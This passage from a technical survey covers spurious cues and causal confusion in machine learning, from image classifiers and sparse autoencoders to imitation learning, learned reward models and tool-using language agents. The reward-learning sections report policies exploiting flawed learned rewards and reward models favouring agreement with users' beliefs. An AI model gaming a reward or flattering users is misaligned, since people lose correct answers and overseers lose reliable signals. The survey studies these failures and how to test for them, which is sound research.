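Neurons in the layer just before ResNet-18's output scored from 0 to 0.8. Some focused consistently on the patch and some on the lesion, while those with intermediate scores switched between the two depending on the image. The patch also affected earlier layers. When the researchers pruned connections that encoded the patch, accuracy on malignant images without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, so some of those connections also helped to recognise cancer.

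Vision transformers, which relate every part of an image to every other part, had no such clear set of patch neurons. Their average score was 0.23, compared with 0.40 for ResNet-18, and some of their components attended to the patch and the lesion together.

Le and colleagues then tried several repairs on ResNet-18.

| Change | Worst-group accuracy | Average neuron score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.40 |
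| Disconnect last-layer neurons that score above 0.7 | 40% | Not reported |
| Retrain only the output weights, on balanced data | 71% | 0.39 |
| Prune connections throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |

Retraining the output weights nearly doubled the worst-group accuracy, although average accuracy fell from 85% to 79%. The neuron scores hardly changed. The network still encoded the patch but relied on it much less. A developer who judged the repair by whether a probe could still find the patch would have rejected the repair.

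Disconnecting the obvious patch neurons, however, barely helped. The cue was spread over many neurons that also carried useful information, and how the output combined them mattered more than a few neurons specialized for the patch. Retraining the output weights is therefore a reasonable repair if the network has learned enough about the lesions themselves. It cannot add features that the earlier layers never learned, and because the network still encodes the patch, further training on the old data could make it rely on the patch again.

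Like any heat map, the score doesn't show what a neuron detects. Le and colleagues found a neuron with a low score that seemed to respond to the edge of the patch, which lies just outside the mask.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are awkward units to study because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find these directions. It rewrites the activity x as

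x = Σ_i f_i(x) · v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a fixed direction, called a feature, and f_i(x) is its strength in the input x. The constant b is the same for all inputs, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises this error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at a time. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there are numbers in x. A person names a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active and checking which words become more or less likely when it is removed.

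Explaining a behaviour can take fewer features than neurons. When Marks and colleagues studied how a small language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of its performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They warn that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because one error term can carry far more information than one neuron.

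### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features to repair a classifier trained on short professional biographies to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label as well as profession, the intended cue, and no reweighting of the examples could have separated the two.

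The classifier used the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Using a method they call SHIFT, the researchers estimated how ablating each feature would affect the classifier's accuracy and selected the 67 features with the largest effects. They read examples for each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words in women's biographies. They then set those 55 to zero.

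The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column shows the share of answers that match the person's gender, treating "nurse" as "woman", so the ideal is 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with the test set's gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
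| 55 features removed, chosen with the test set's gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first row implies that the original classifier correctly classified 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT with retraining almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses. It relied instead on the researchers' judgement that gender should not count.

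#### Deleting the words instead

The 2025 post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task was too easy. Of the 55 features, 10 came from the model's first step, which converts each word or part of a word into numbers without using context. Removing only those 10 gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

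Much of SHIFT's benefit therefore came from ignoring particular words, and the post shows that this doesn't require an autoencoder. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies before training gave 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in the worst group, the same as SHIFT with retraining. This result used activity from an earlier layer than Marks and colleagues used, and at their layer, deleting the words gave 86.5%.

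The post shows that success on this task is weak evidence for SHIFT, but not that SHIFT fails on harder tasks. Word deletion also requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem, while people using SHIFT can discover the cue as they read the features. A fair test would need a cue that no list of words captures, such as a reward model's preference for flattering answers over correct ones.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for one subject area and raised SHIFT's profession accuracy by 1.7%. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) applied autoencoders where retraining or collecting more data is impractical, as it often is in medicine.

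*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces computation by not intervening at all. It records the network's activity once and fits a sparse regression that predicts later features from earlier ones. Its maps were about as accurate as those from intervention-based methods on a benchmark with known answers. But the method is open to the same objection as a probe, since two features may be correlated because a third drives both. Yin and colleagues say they aim to find which components influence which, not to measure the causal effect of each connection. Someone debugging a model could use such a map to choose features with little computation, then ablate them.

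### Comparisons with simpler methods

If autoencoder features correspond to the concepts a network uses, a probe built from them should need less data and stay more accurate when conditions change. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets. They compared probes that used a few autoencoder features with ordinary classifiers, such as logistic regression, trained on the network's raw activity. The autoencoder probes gave no overall advantage, even with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

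Performance fell on shifted data. For example, one feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. Removing features that looked spurious helped a little on some datasets, but most of the loss came from relevant features like this one failing to generalise.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

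Autoencoders might still be worth using if they revealed cues that other methods miss, but in one promising case, logistic regression would have exposed the same cue. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found an autoencoder feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, so a classifier could do well without recognising anything else about the writing. When the researchers ran their logistic regression on other text, it too was most active on punctuation.

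These studies are strong evidence against using autoencoders where a linear probe would work. But they mostly compare ways of detecting a property, so they don't show that linear probes can replace ablation as a test of what the model's output depends on.

### When the feature's name is wrong

SHIFT depends on people understanding the features they remove. A language model had described one feature in Kantamneni and colleagues' study as "names of researchers and scientific authors", but the feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. Someone who relied on the description could easily have removed or kept the feature by mistake.

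In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt about whether autoencoders find the true features. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a concern for debugging because they could miss a cue that appears in only a small share of cases.

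Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose directions or activation patterns stayed at or near random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. Readable descriptions and successful edits are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the concepts the network uses. If ablating a feature changes the output, the output depends on that direction, but finding out what the direction represents requires a separate test.

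Lee and colleagues give the example of a model translating "the doctor" into Spanish, where one neuron makes the model choose the masculine article instead of the feminine. The model is biased if the neuron responds to doctors, but is marking gender correctly if it responds to men. If all the doctors in the available examples are men and all the men are doctors, ablating the neuron has the same effect on those examples in both cases. Only sentences about female doctors, or men in other jobs, can distinguish them.

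The profession classifier could have had this problem, since its training data also merged gender and profession. But the autoencoders were trained on a large collection of general text, in which the two often vary separately. If they had been trained on the biographies of male professors and female nurses, they might not have learned separate gender features that could be removed.

### When an ablation misleads

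An ablation can have no effect even though the component matters, because another part of the network does the same job. Change the toy detector so that it uses whichever is larger, the token neuron or the scanner neuron:

−3 + 2 × shadow + 3 × max(token, scanner)

The network still outputs 50% for X-ray A. Ablating only the token neuron leaves the output at 50% because the scanner neuron is still 1, and ablating only the scanner neuron also changes nothing. A tester who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither affects the output. Ablating them together lowers it to 5%. Patching either neuron's activation from X-ray A into the network's run on X-ray B, which has neither cue, raises the output from 5% to 50%. It is therefore worth ablating related components together and adding the suspected activity to inputs that lack it.

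Le and colleagues found signs of such a backup in the skin lesion network. They pruned it once to remove what it used for benign lesions without a patch, and once to remove what it used for those with a patch. Accuracy on benign lesions with a patch stayed above 90% both times, apparently because the network could recognise them from either the patch or the lesion. The evidence is indirect because they chose what to prune by training on the remaining groups, and that training may have strengthened the other route.

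An ablation can also have too large an effect if it puts the network in a state that no real input produces. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 for X-rays without the token and 6 for X-rays with it, and the detector adds this number to the log-odds, so the token contributes 1. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the log-odds by 6, which makes the token look six times as important as it is. Patching in the value from an X-ray without the token gives the correct change of 1. Zero is a safer choice for sparse autoencoder features, since most of them are zero on most inputs.

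Even a patch with a realistic value can create an unrealistic combination. For example, one neuron may be active as if a token were present, while the rest of the network's activity comes from an image taken at a hospital that doesn't use tokens. As with edited images, the tester needs a control, in this case changes of similar size to randomly chosen components. Lee and colleagues add that the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs, or changes behaviours other than the intended one. The tester therefore needs to repeat a result from a few examples on many more, including kinds of examples that weren't used to choose the component.

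## Test systems that act: imitation, learned rewards and tool use

A driving program influences its next input, unlike a model that classifies X-rays. If the program brakes, the next camera image shows a slower car and a lit brake light. A correlation that held in the training data can therefore fail as soon as the system starts to act. Clinical models can also change their own future data, but this takes months, while a car or robot does it many times a second.

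The simplest way to train such a system is behavioural cloning. Developers record an expert and train a policy, a function from observations to actions, to predict what the expert did at each step. Small errors can accumulate. Suppose a clone makes a mistake at one step in 1,000 in the situations the expert encountered, and each run lasts 100 steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, we would expect 0.1 mistakes per run. But an early mistake can put the clone in a situation the expert never encountered, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains that, in the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the run's length, here to 100² × 0.001 = 10.

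### More input, worse driving

In de Haan and colleagues' brake-light example, a program trained with the dashboard visible drives badly, but the same program trained with the dashboard masked drives well. To test whether extra input could make a program perform worse, they added the expert's previous action to the input in five standard control tasks, including the video game Pong and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen.

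All the policies predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings almost perfectly. When they controlled the game or robot, the policies given the previous action as input either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or failed completely. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the validation error and the score.

de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier study of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both policies saw overhead images, but only one also received the car's recent path.

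| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Adding history lowered perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the expert's choices, but it also cut the distance driven by almost half and nearly doubled the collisions. The collision counts varied a lot (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without), so the distance is the stronger evidence.

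The two main warning signs of causal confusion in a system that acts are that more input makes its behaviour worse and that it behaves poorly despite a low validation error. Ordinary overfitting does not explain this pattern, because an overfitted policy would do worse on held-out recordings, but the policy with history did better on them.

### Copycat policies and stopped cars

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the most common form of this fault, which they call the copycat problem. Suppose a recording shows a driver waiting at a red light and then accelerating when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong at only one step of the recording, but a car that used it would never start moving. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's successive actions are strongly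 correlated and the policy can work out past actions from its input, which it can often do from two consecutive camera frames.

As early as 2006, Muller and colleagues warned that a steering system given several frames would just continue the current rate of turn, so "the robot would simply turn in circles." *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, quotes the passage.

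*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a related fault, the inertia problem, in which simulated cars stopped too often and had trouble starting again. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary at the next moment, so the policy learned to link low speed with not accelerating. The policy needs the speed input to decide when to accelerate or brake, so Codevilla and colleagues kept it but trained the network to estimate speed from the camera image as well, which made it less dependent on that input.

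Wen and colleagues' test for whether a policy copies its earlier actions needs only a record of those actions. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six simulated robot tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In the Hopper task, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating its last movement instead of bending.

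Their remedy adds an opponent network trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. Training penalises the policy when the opponent succeeds. The opponent also receives the correct next action, so the policy is not penalised for keeping information that the two actions share. Other researchers control what the policy attends to. *BPP* (2026) notes that adding history still often harms robot imitation, and instead gives the policy only a few important past moments, selected by a vision-language model. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where human players and drivers looked, and trained the policy's image network to be most active in the same places. This works only to the extent that experts look at what matters, and the researchers acknowledge that experts are sometimes distracted.

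### Swap one input at a time

A policy with a low validation error can behave poorly for other reasons, such as a simulator that responds more slowly than the policy was trained to handle. A direct way to check for copying is to replace one input with its value from another moment and see how much the action changes.

In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) used this test on a policy for flying a simulated drone through forests. The policy had learned from about 5.5 million frames of expert flight, and the median error of its velocity commands on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second. But the policy failed all 60 test missions. When Lee replaced the policy's record of its last command with one from another frame, the new command changed by a median of 0.85 metres per second. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed the command by only 0.01. The policy was mostly repeating its last command, which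 works well on expert recordings because the expert's command hardly changes from one frame to the next.

Lee then withheld the last command, but the new policy copied the drone's measured velocity instead. DAgger worked better. In this method, the learner acts, the expert supplies the correct actions for the situations it reached, and these examples are added to the training data. The policy completed 21.1% of missions after one round but only 12.8% after a second. None of four further training recipes aimed at the shortcut did better than the first round. Lee trained each recipe only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

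A separate safety layer that overrides dangerous commands raised the first-round policy's success rate from 21.1% to 52.2% but didn't remove the shortcut. Crashes fell from 72.2% to 22.2% of missions, while timeouts rose from 2.8% to 23.3%. A higher success rate is therefore not evidence that a policy has stopped copying, so the tester should repeat the swap test after every repair.

### Search for the right causal graph

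de Haan and colleagues propose a way to find out which inputs a policy should use. Their method assumes that n separate variables describe each situation. A candidate causal graph is a list G of n ones and zeros, in which a one means that the variable affects the expert's action. The method has three steps:

1. Train one network on all the candidate graphs together. For each training example, draw G at random, set the variables marked zero to zero, and give the network both the masked variables and G. The same network then contains a different policy for every graph.
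2. Test some of these policies. In the version with trial runs, pick a graph, let its policy act for a whole episode and record the total reward. In the version with expert queries, find situations where the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts a graph's score from its ones and zeros, and use it to pick more promising graphs. For trial runs, repeat the second and third steps and keep the graph with the best predicted score. With expert queries, the same answers can score all the graphs.

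In the driving example, policies that see the brake light would drive badly, so the light would get a negative weight and the search would drop it. The linear formula makes the search manageable. The researchers described each Pong screen with 30 numbers, which gives about a billion possible graphs, but the formula needs only 30 weights and a constant. However, it cannot capture cases where two variables are useful only in combination.

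With trial runs, the method took tens of episodes to find the correct variables for Hopper and for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. To do comparably well, DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. In the video games, trial runs helped but expert queries did not, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring points.

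The demonstrations alone could not have shown which variables caused the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the irrelevant variable carried more information about the expert's action than one of the two real causes did. Adjusting for the previous situation and action did not help, because together they almost determine the present situation, leaving nearly no variation to analyse.

The method is hard to apply outside a simulator. Trial runs let bad policies act, which would be dangerous on a road. The method also needs separate variables. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar variables together, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. A camera image is not divided into variables such as "pedestrian" and "brake light", so another network has to find them first.

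### Is this really a causal error?

De Haan and colleagues describe the previous situation and action as a confounder of the present situation and the expert's next action. Spencer and colleagues argue that there is no true confounding in those experiments, because the policy could observe all the relevant variables and P(action | do(situation)) therefore equals P(action | situation). With unlimited demonstrations covering every situation, and a flexible enough model, cloning would recover the expert's policy even with the brake light in view.

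On this account, the fault is covariate shift, a change in how often different inputs occur, and feedback makes it worse. The policy makes some errors because its data or flexibility is limited. Those errors alter a feature the policy relies on because it predicts the expert's actions well, and the altered feature leads to more errors.

If the problem is covariate shift, demonstrations that cover the situations the learner gets into should fix it, even if the policy keeps all its inputs. If a hidden variable affects both the cue and the expert's action, more demonstrations of the same kind will leave the policy wrong. Spencer and colleagues accept this second prediction but don't think it applies to de Haan and colleagues' tests.

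They have some evidence for their view. They repeated experiments in which cloning had reportedly done badly, including de Haan and colleagues', and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different models. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554. They conclude that the standard tests are too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers see in real robots. De Haan and colleagues also found that some policies caught up after many more demonstrations, which fits this account.

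One remedy keeps all the inputs and uses a simulator to find out which situations the learner reaches. If a situation takes up 1% of the expert's time and 5% of the learner's, its demonstrations get five times the weight in training. This cannot work for situations the expert never visited, because there are no demonstrations to reweight. For those, the expert has to supply the correct actions, as in DAgger.

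Hidden variables do occur in practice, though. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) consider clinicians who respond to a patient's underlying condition, while the policy receives only laboratory values that depend partly on how the hospital calibrates its devices. They show that if the policy moves to a hospital with different calibration, cloning can have a bias that more demonstrations do not remove. This shift does not depend on the policy's own actions. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a simulated ant-like robot that cannot observe which way its body is facing and has a compass that the wind disturbs. Policies that rely on the compass steer the robot into walls when the wind changes, so the causal methods do not use the compass.

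The explanations can be hard to separate, as in the drone example. Millions of demonstrations did not stop the policy from copying its last command, and expert answers for situations the policy itself reached helped only up to a point. But the expert had information that the policy lacked, and the policy's camera had a narrow field of view, so either a hidden variable or a limited model could explain the plateau. The swap test is useful in both cases because it shows that the policy depends on its last command.

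### A correction module that starts from scratch

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the harmful input is part of the training target. The goal was to improve a robot on site without retraining its large base model. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and a small module learns a correction to add to the base model's action.

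Let b be the base model's action, h the operator's action, and s the camera images and the robot's state. The target for the correction is h − b. It may seem natural to give b to the module as an input, so that its output is Δ(b, s). The error is then

Δ(b, s) − (h − b) = (b + Δ(b, s)) − h

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that outputs b + Δ(b, s) and is trained to match the operator directly. Since Δ can be any function of b and s, b + Δ can be too, so the two training problems have the same solutions and the same lowest error. The module has to learn the operator's whole action without any help from the base model's skill.

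Suppose the operator always moves a plug 7 mm, while the base model commands 10 mm on one attempt and 12 mm on another. The corrections are −3 mm and −5 mm. A module that receives the command as input can fit both with the rule "7 minus the command", but this cancels the base model's contribution, and the module must learn to work out the 7 mm from the images. A module that doesn't receive the command learns an average correction of −4 mm. The resulting movements of 6 mm and 8 mm are less exact in this example, but the module has much less to learn and the base model still determines most of the movement.

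In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the base model succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a module that received the base action lowered this to 40%, whereas a module that received only the size of the base model's intended movement raised it to 95%. The percentages suggest about 40 trials per setting, so the fall from 57.5% to 40% could be due to chance, but the gap between 40% and 95% could not. On a real robot that inserted plugs into sockets, two hours of corrections raised success from 10% to 53.3%, whereas retraining the base model with two hours of human corrections gave 20%.

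Guo and colleagues say that no amount of data removes the shortcut. This is true of the equivalence, but with enough data a module could learn to imitate the operator well, so the equivalence is mainly harmful when corrections are scarce. The theorem also allows the module to be any function and does not penalize large corrections, whereas the real module is a small network with such a penalty. The evidence that the extra input harms the real module therefore comes from the experiment rather than the proof.

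### Rewards learned from preferences

Many systems learn from a reward, a score for how well they did, instead of copying an expert. If nobody can write down a suitable reward, developers can train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers behaviour B to behaviour A is

P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

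where r is the learned reward. If B scores 2 points more than A, the formula gives 88%. Reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour with a high learned reward. This search makes any confusion in the reward model worse, because it leads the system towards unusual situations that the model wrongly scores highly.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 preferences per task from a known true reward, so the data contained no human errors.

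| Task | Accuracy on new preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning itself worked. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 points under that reward, while the better robot, trained on the true reward, scored only 124.

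The feeding robot's mistake involved a relevant variable. In the training data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from in front, where a reward for reducing the distance to the mouth has the same value as a reward for moving the spoon backwards. Both give −20 when the spoon is 20 cm in front of the mouth and 0 when it is at the mouth. But 20 cm behind the mouth, the correct reward is −20 and the confused one is +20, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with reward, and the arm learned to fold up and spin.

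Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot but not the feeding robot, as one would expect from the causes of their mistakes. Hiding a relevant variable was harmful. When the reward model in the feeding task could not observe the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Accuracy on new preferences predicted behaviour poorly, and some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

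A better test is to train a policy on the reward model and have people compare its behaviour with ordinary good behaviour. If the reward model scores the policy's behaviour higher but people don't prefer it, the reward model is wrong. If the good behaviour scores higher and people also prefer it, the policy may have failed to learn, or may have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example of a wrong goal from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin, and a tester can expose this by moving the coin.

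### Reward models for language

Developers also use reward models to train chatbots. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines several cues that these models may reward, including length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type. Length is the best studied. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the answers people prefer tend to be longer than the ones they reject, and reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a slight difference.

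*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.37 in three reward models with 8 billion parameters. A longer answer may be better because it contains more, so these correlations do not prove confusion. To separate length from content, a tester can pad an answer with repetition and see whether its reward rises. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), by contrast, several reward models gave lower scores to longer answers in mathematics.

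Corrections can worsen the bias they target or cause other errors. One correction in *One Bias After Another* raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 in one of the models. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that reduced the correlation but more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer. It also warns that suppressing one cue can shift the optimisation to others. This happened when Lee withheld the drone's last command and the policy copied the drone's velocity instead.

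Some cues come from the human judgements themselves. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. A reward model that favours agreement therefore predicts its raters correctly, and will do well on new preferences from similar raters. It is confused only if the task is to reward true or helpful answers, so testing for this confusion requires questions where the user is wrong and someone has checked the facts.

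### Agents that call tools for the wrong reason

Language-model agents can use tools such as web search or a program that runs code. Developers often train them with a reward based only on the final answer, so an unnecessary tool call doesn't lower the reward if the answer is still right.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running code helps. In each experiment they added an irrelevant cue to all the questions of one type. They gave the trained model each test question with and without the cue and compared how often it called the tool.

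One cue, a label resembling a reference to a web index, appeared only on the factual questions in training. On a set of school mathematics problems, the agent's web search rate was 0.9% without the label and 40.1% with it. Accuracy only fell from 84.4% to 83.0% with the label, so a test of final answers would have missed the problem. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, raised the search rate on these problems by only 9.5 percentage points, but accuracy was 93.4% without it and 81.6% with it.

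The shortcut did not form in every experiment. Code-like cues that had been added to the mathematics problems in training had little effect on how often the agent ran code for factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent had not learned the mathematics task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers put the code-like cues on the factual questions instead, the cues raised the search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 percentage points.

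The formatting cue raised the search rate on harder mathematics problems by 11.7 percentage points when 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, but had no effect when 70% were. This threshold may be different for other cues and longer training, since each experiment used only 1,000 questions, 30 training steps and one random seed.

Yang and colleagues largely removed the shortcut by having another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. With this penalty, the cues raised the search rate on mathematics by at most 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy did not fall. An agent that had stopped searching would show no increase either, so a tester should also check that the agent still searches when a factual question requires it.

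## Decide whether a feature the model uses is a cause

Edits, attributions and ablations can show that a model's output depends on a feature. But people who read these results often want to know what to change to get a better outcome. An explanation in machine learning generally covers "how a model works, not how the world works" (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*), so even a completely faithful one can lead to a bad decision about what to change.

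### A company that wants to keep its subscribers

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* with a simulation of 10,000 customers whose subscriptions are up for renewal. They wrote the program that generates the data, so they know the true effect of every variable. They trained boosted trees to predict renewal from eight features and explained the predictions with SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values. How much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has run into also affect the data, but both variables are hidden from the model.

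The most important features according to SHAP were the discount, ad spend and the number of bugs reported, but all three are misleading if used to decide what to do.

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the SHAP plots | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Salespeople give bigger discounts to customers with less need |
| Ad spend | None | Positive | Usage and recent upgrades raise both ad spend and renewal |
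| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | Another feature, interactions, carries part of the effect |
| Economy | Positive | Positive | No difference |

The simulation code shows why the discount looks harmful. One extra unit of product need, which is about one standard deviation, adds 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal. Raising the discount from zero to its maximum of 50% adds only 0.175. The model doesn't have need as an input, so a big discount mostly acts as a sign that the customer has little use for the product.

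As with the insurer and the pneumonia model, none of this matters if the finance department only wants to forecast revenue. But if another team used the same plots to decide how to keep customers, it would cut discounts and buy more advertising, and might even conclude that bugs increase renewals. The model gets the economy's effect right because the economy is independent of everything else that affects renewal. Such independence is rare outside an experiment.

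### Double machine learning

The problem with ad spend is fixable because the data include both of its confounders, monthly usage and time since the last upgrade. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict ad spend from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and estimate how the leftover part of renewal changes with the leftover part of ad spend.

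Suppose the first model predicts an ad spend of 0.60 for a customer and the actual figure is 0.63. The second model predicts a 70% chance that she renews, and she does. Her leftovers are 0.03 and 0.30. If advertising works, customers who saw more of it than predicted from their usage and upgrades should also renew more often than predicted.

Ad spend has no effect in the simulation, and the method correctly found no evidence of one (P = 0.85). But a high P-value alone would be a poor reason to cancel a real advertising budget. Simulated ad spend varies by at most 10% among customers with the same usage and upgrade history, so the third step could easily miss a modest effect.

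The method failed for the discount. It estimated a large negative effect even after controlling for all the other recorded features, because none of them fully captures how much a customer needs the product. A more flexible model or data from more customers would not help.

Sales calls need the opposite treatment. In the simulation, one more call adds about 0.27 to the log-odds of renewal, but only 0.035 of this is direct. The rest comes mostly from increasing the customer's need for the product and the number of interactions. Controlling for interactions removes the part of the effect that comes through them. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP plot came closer to the true effect.

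They advise controlling for a feature when in doubt, because this tends only to hide or divide a real effect, while leaving out a confounder can create a false one. This is reasonable for confounders and mediators but wrong for colliders. For example, controlling for respiratory disease in the covid-19 study could have made smoking look protective.

### When a partial dependence plot is causal

A partial dependence plot is another common way to display a black-box model. To draw one for intensive care, we enter "yes" for every patient, leave all their other features as recorded, and average the model's predictions. Then we do the same with "no". For a model g, a feature value x and the other features c_i of patient i, the plotted value is

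(1/n) Σ_i g(x, c_i)

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this is the back-door adjustment formula with all the other features as Z. The plot therefore shows the effect of x on the real outcome if the model predicts well and the other features satisfy the back-door criterion, meaning that they block all confounding and include nothing that x affects.

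An invented example shows how much the second condition matters. Half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and intensive care halves every patient's risk of death.

| Patients | Share who get intensive care | Deaths with it | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 15% | 30% |
| Mild | 10% | 2% | 4% |

Eight in nine of the patients in intensive care are severe cases, so 13.6% of them die. Among the other patients, only two in eleven are severe cases, and 8.7% die. If the model has severity as a feature, its plot averages over the whole hospital and gives the correct figures of (15% + 2%)/2 = 8.5% with intensive care and (30% + 4%)/2 = 17% without it. If nobody recorded severity, the plot gives 13.6% and 8.7%, so a treatment that halves deaths seems to increase them by more than half. This second model still correctly predicts the average death rate for each value of its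 one feature, and nothing in its plot warns the reader that the apparent effect of treatment is wrong.

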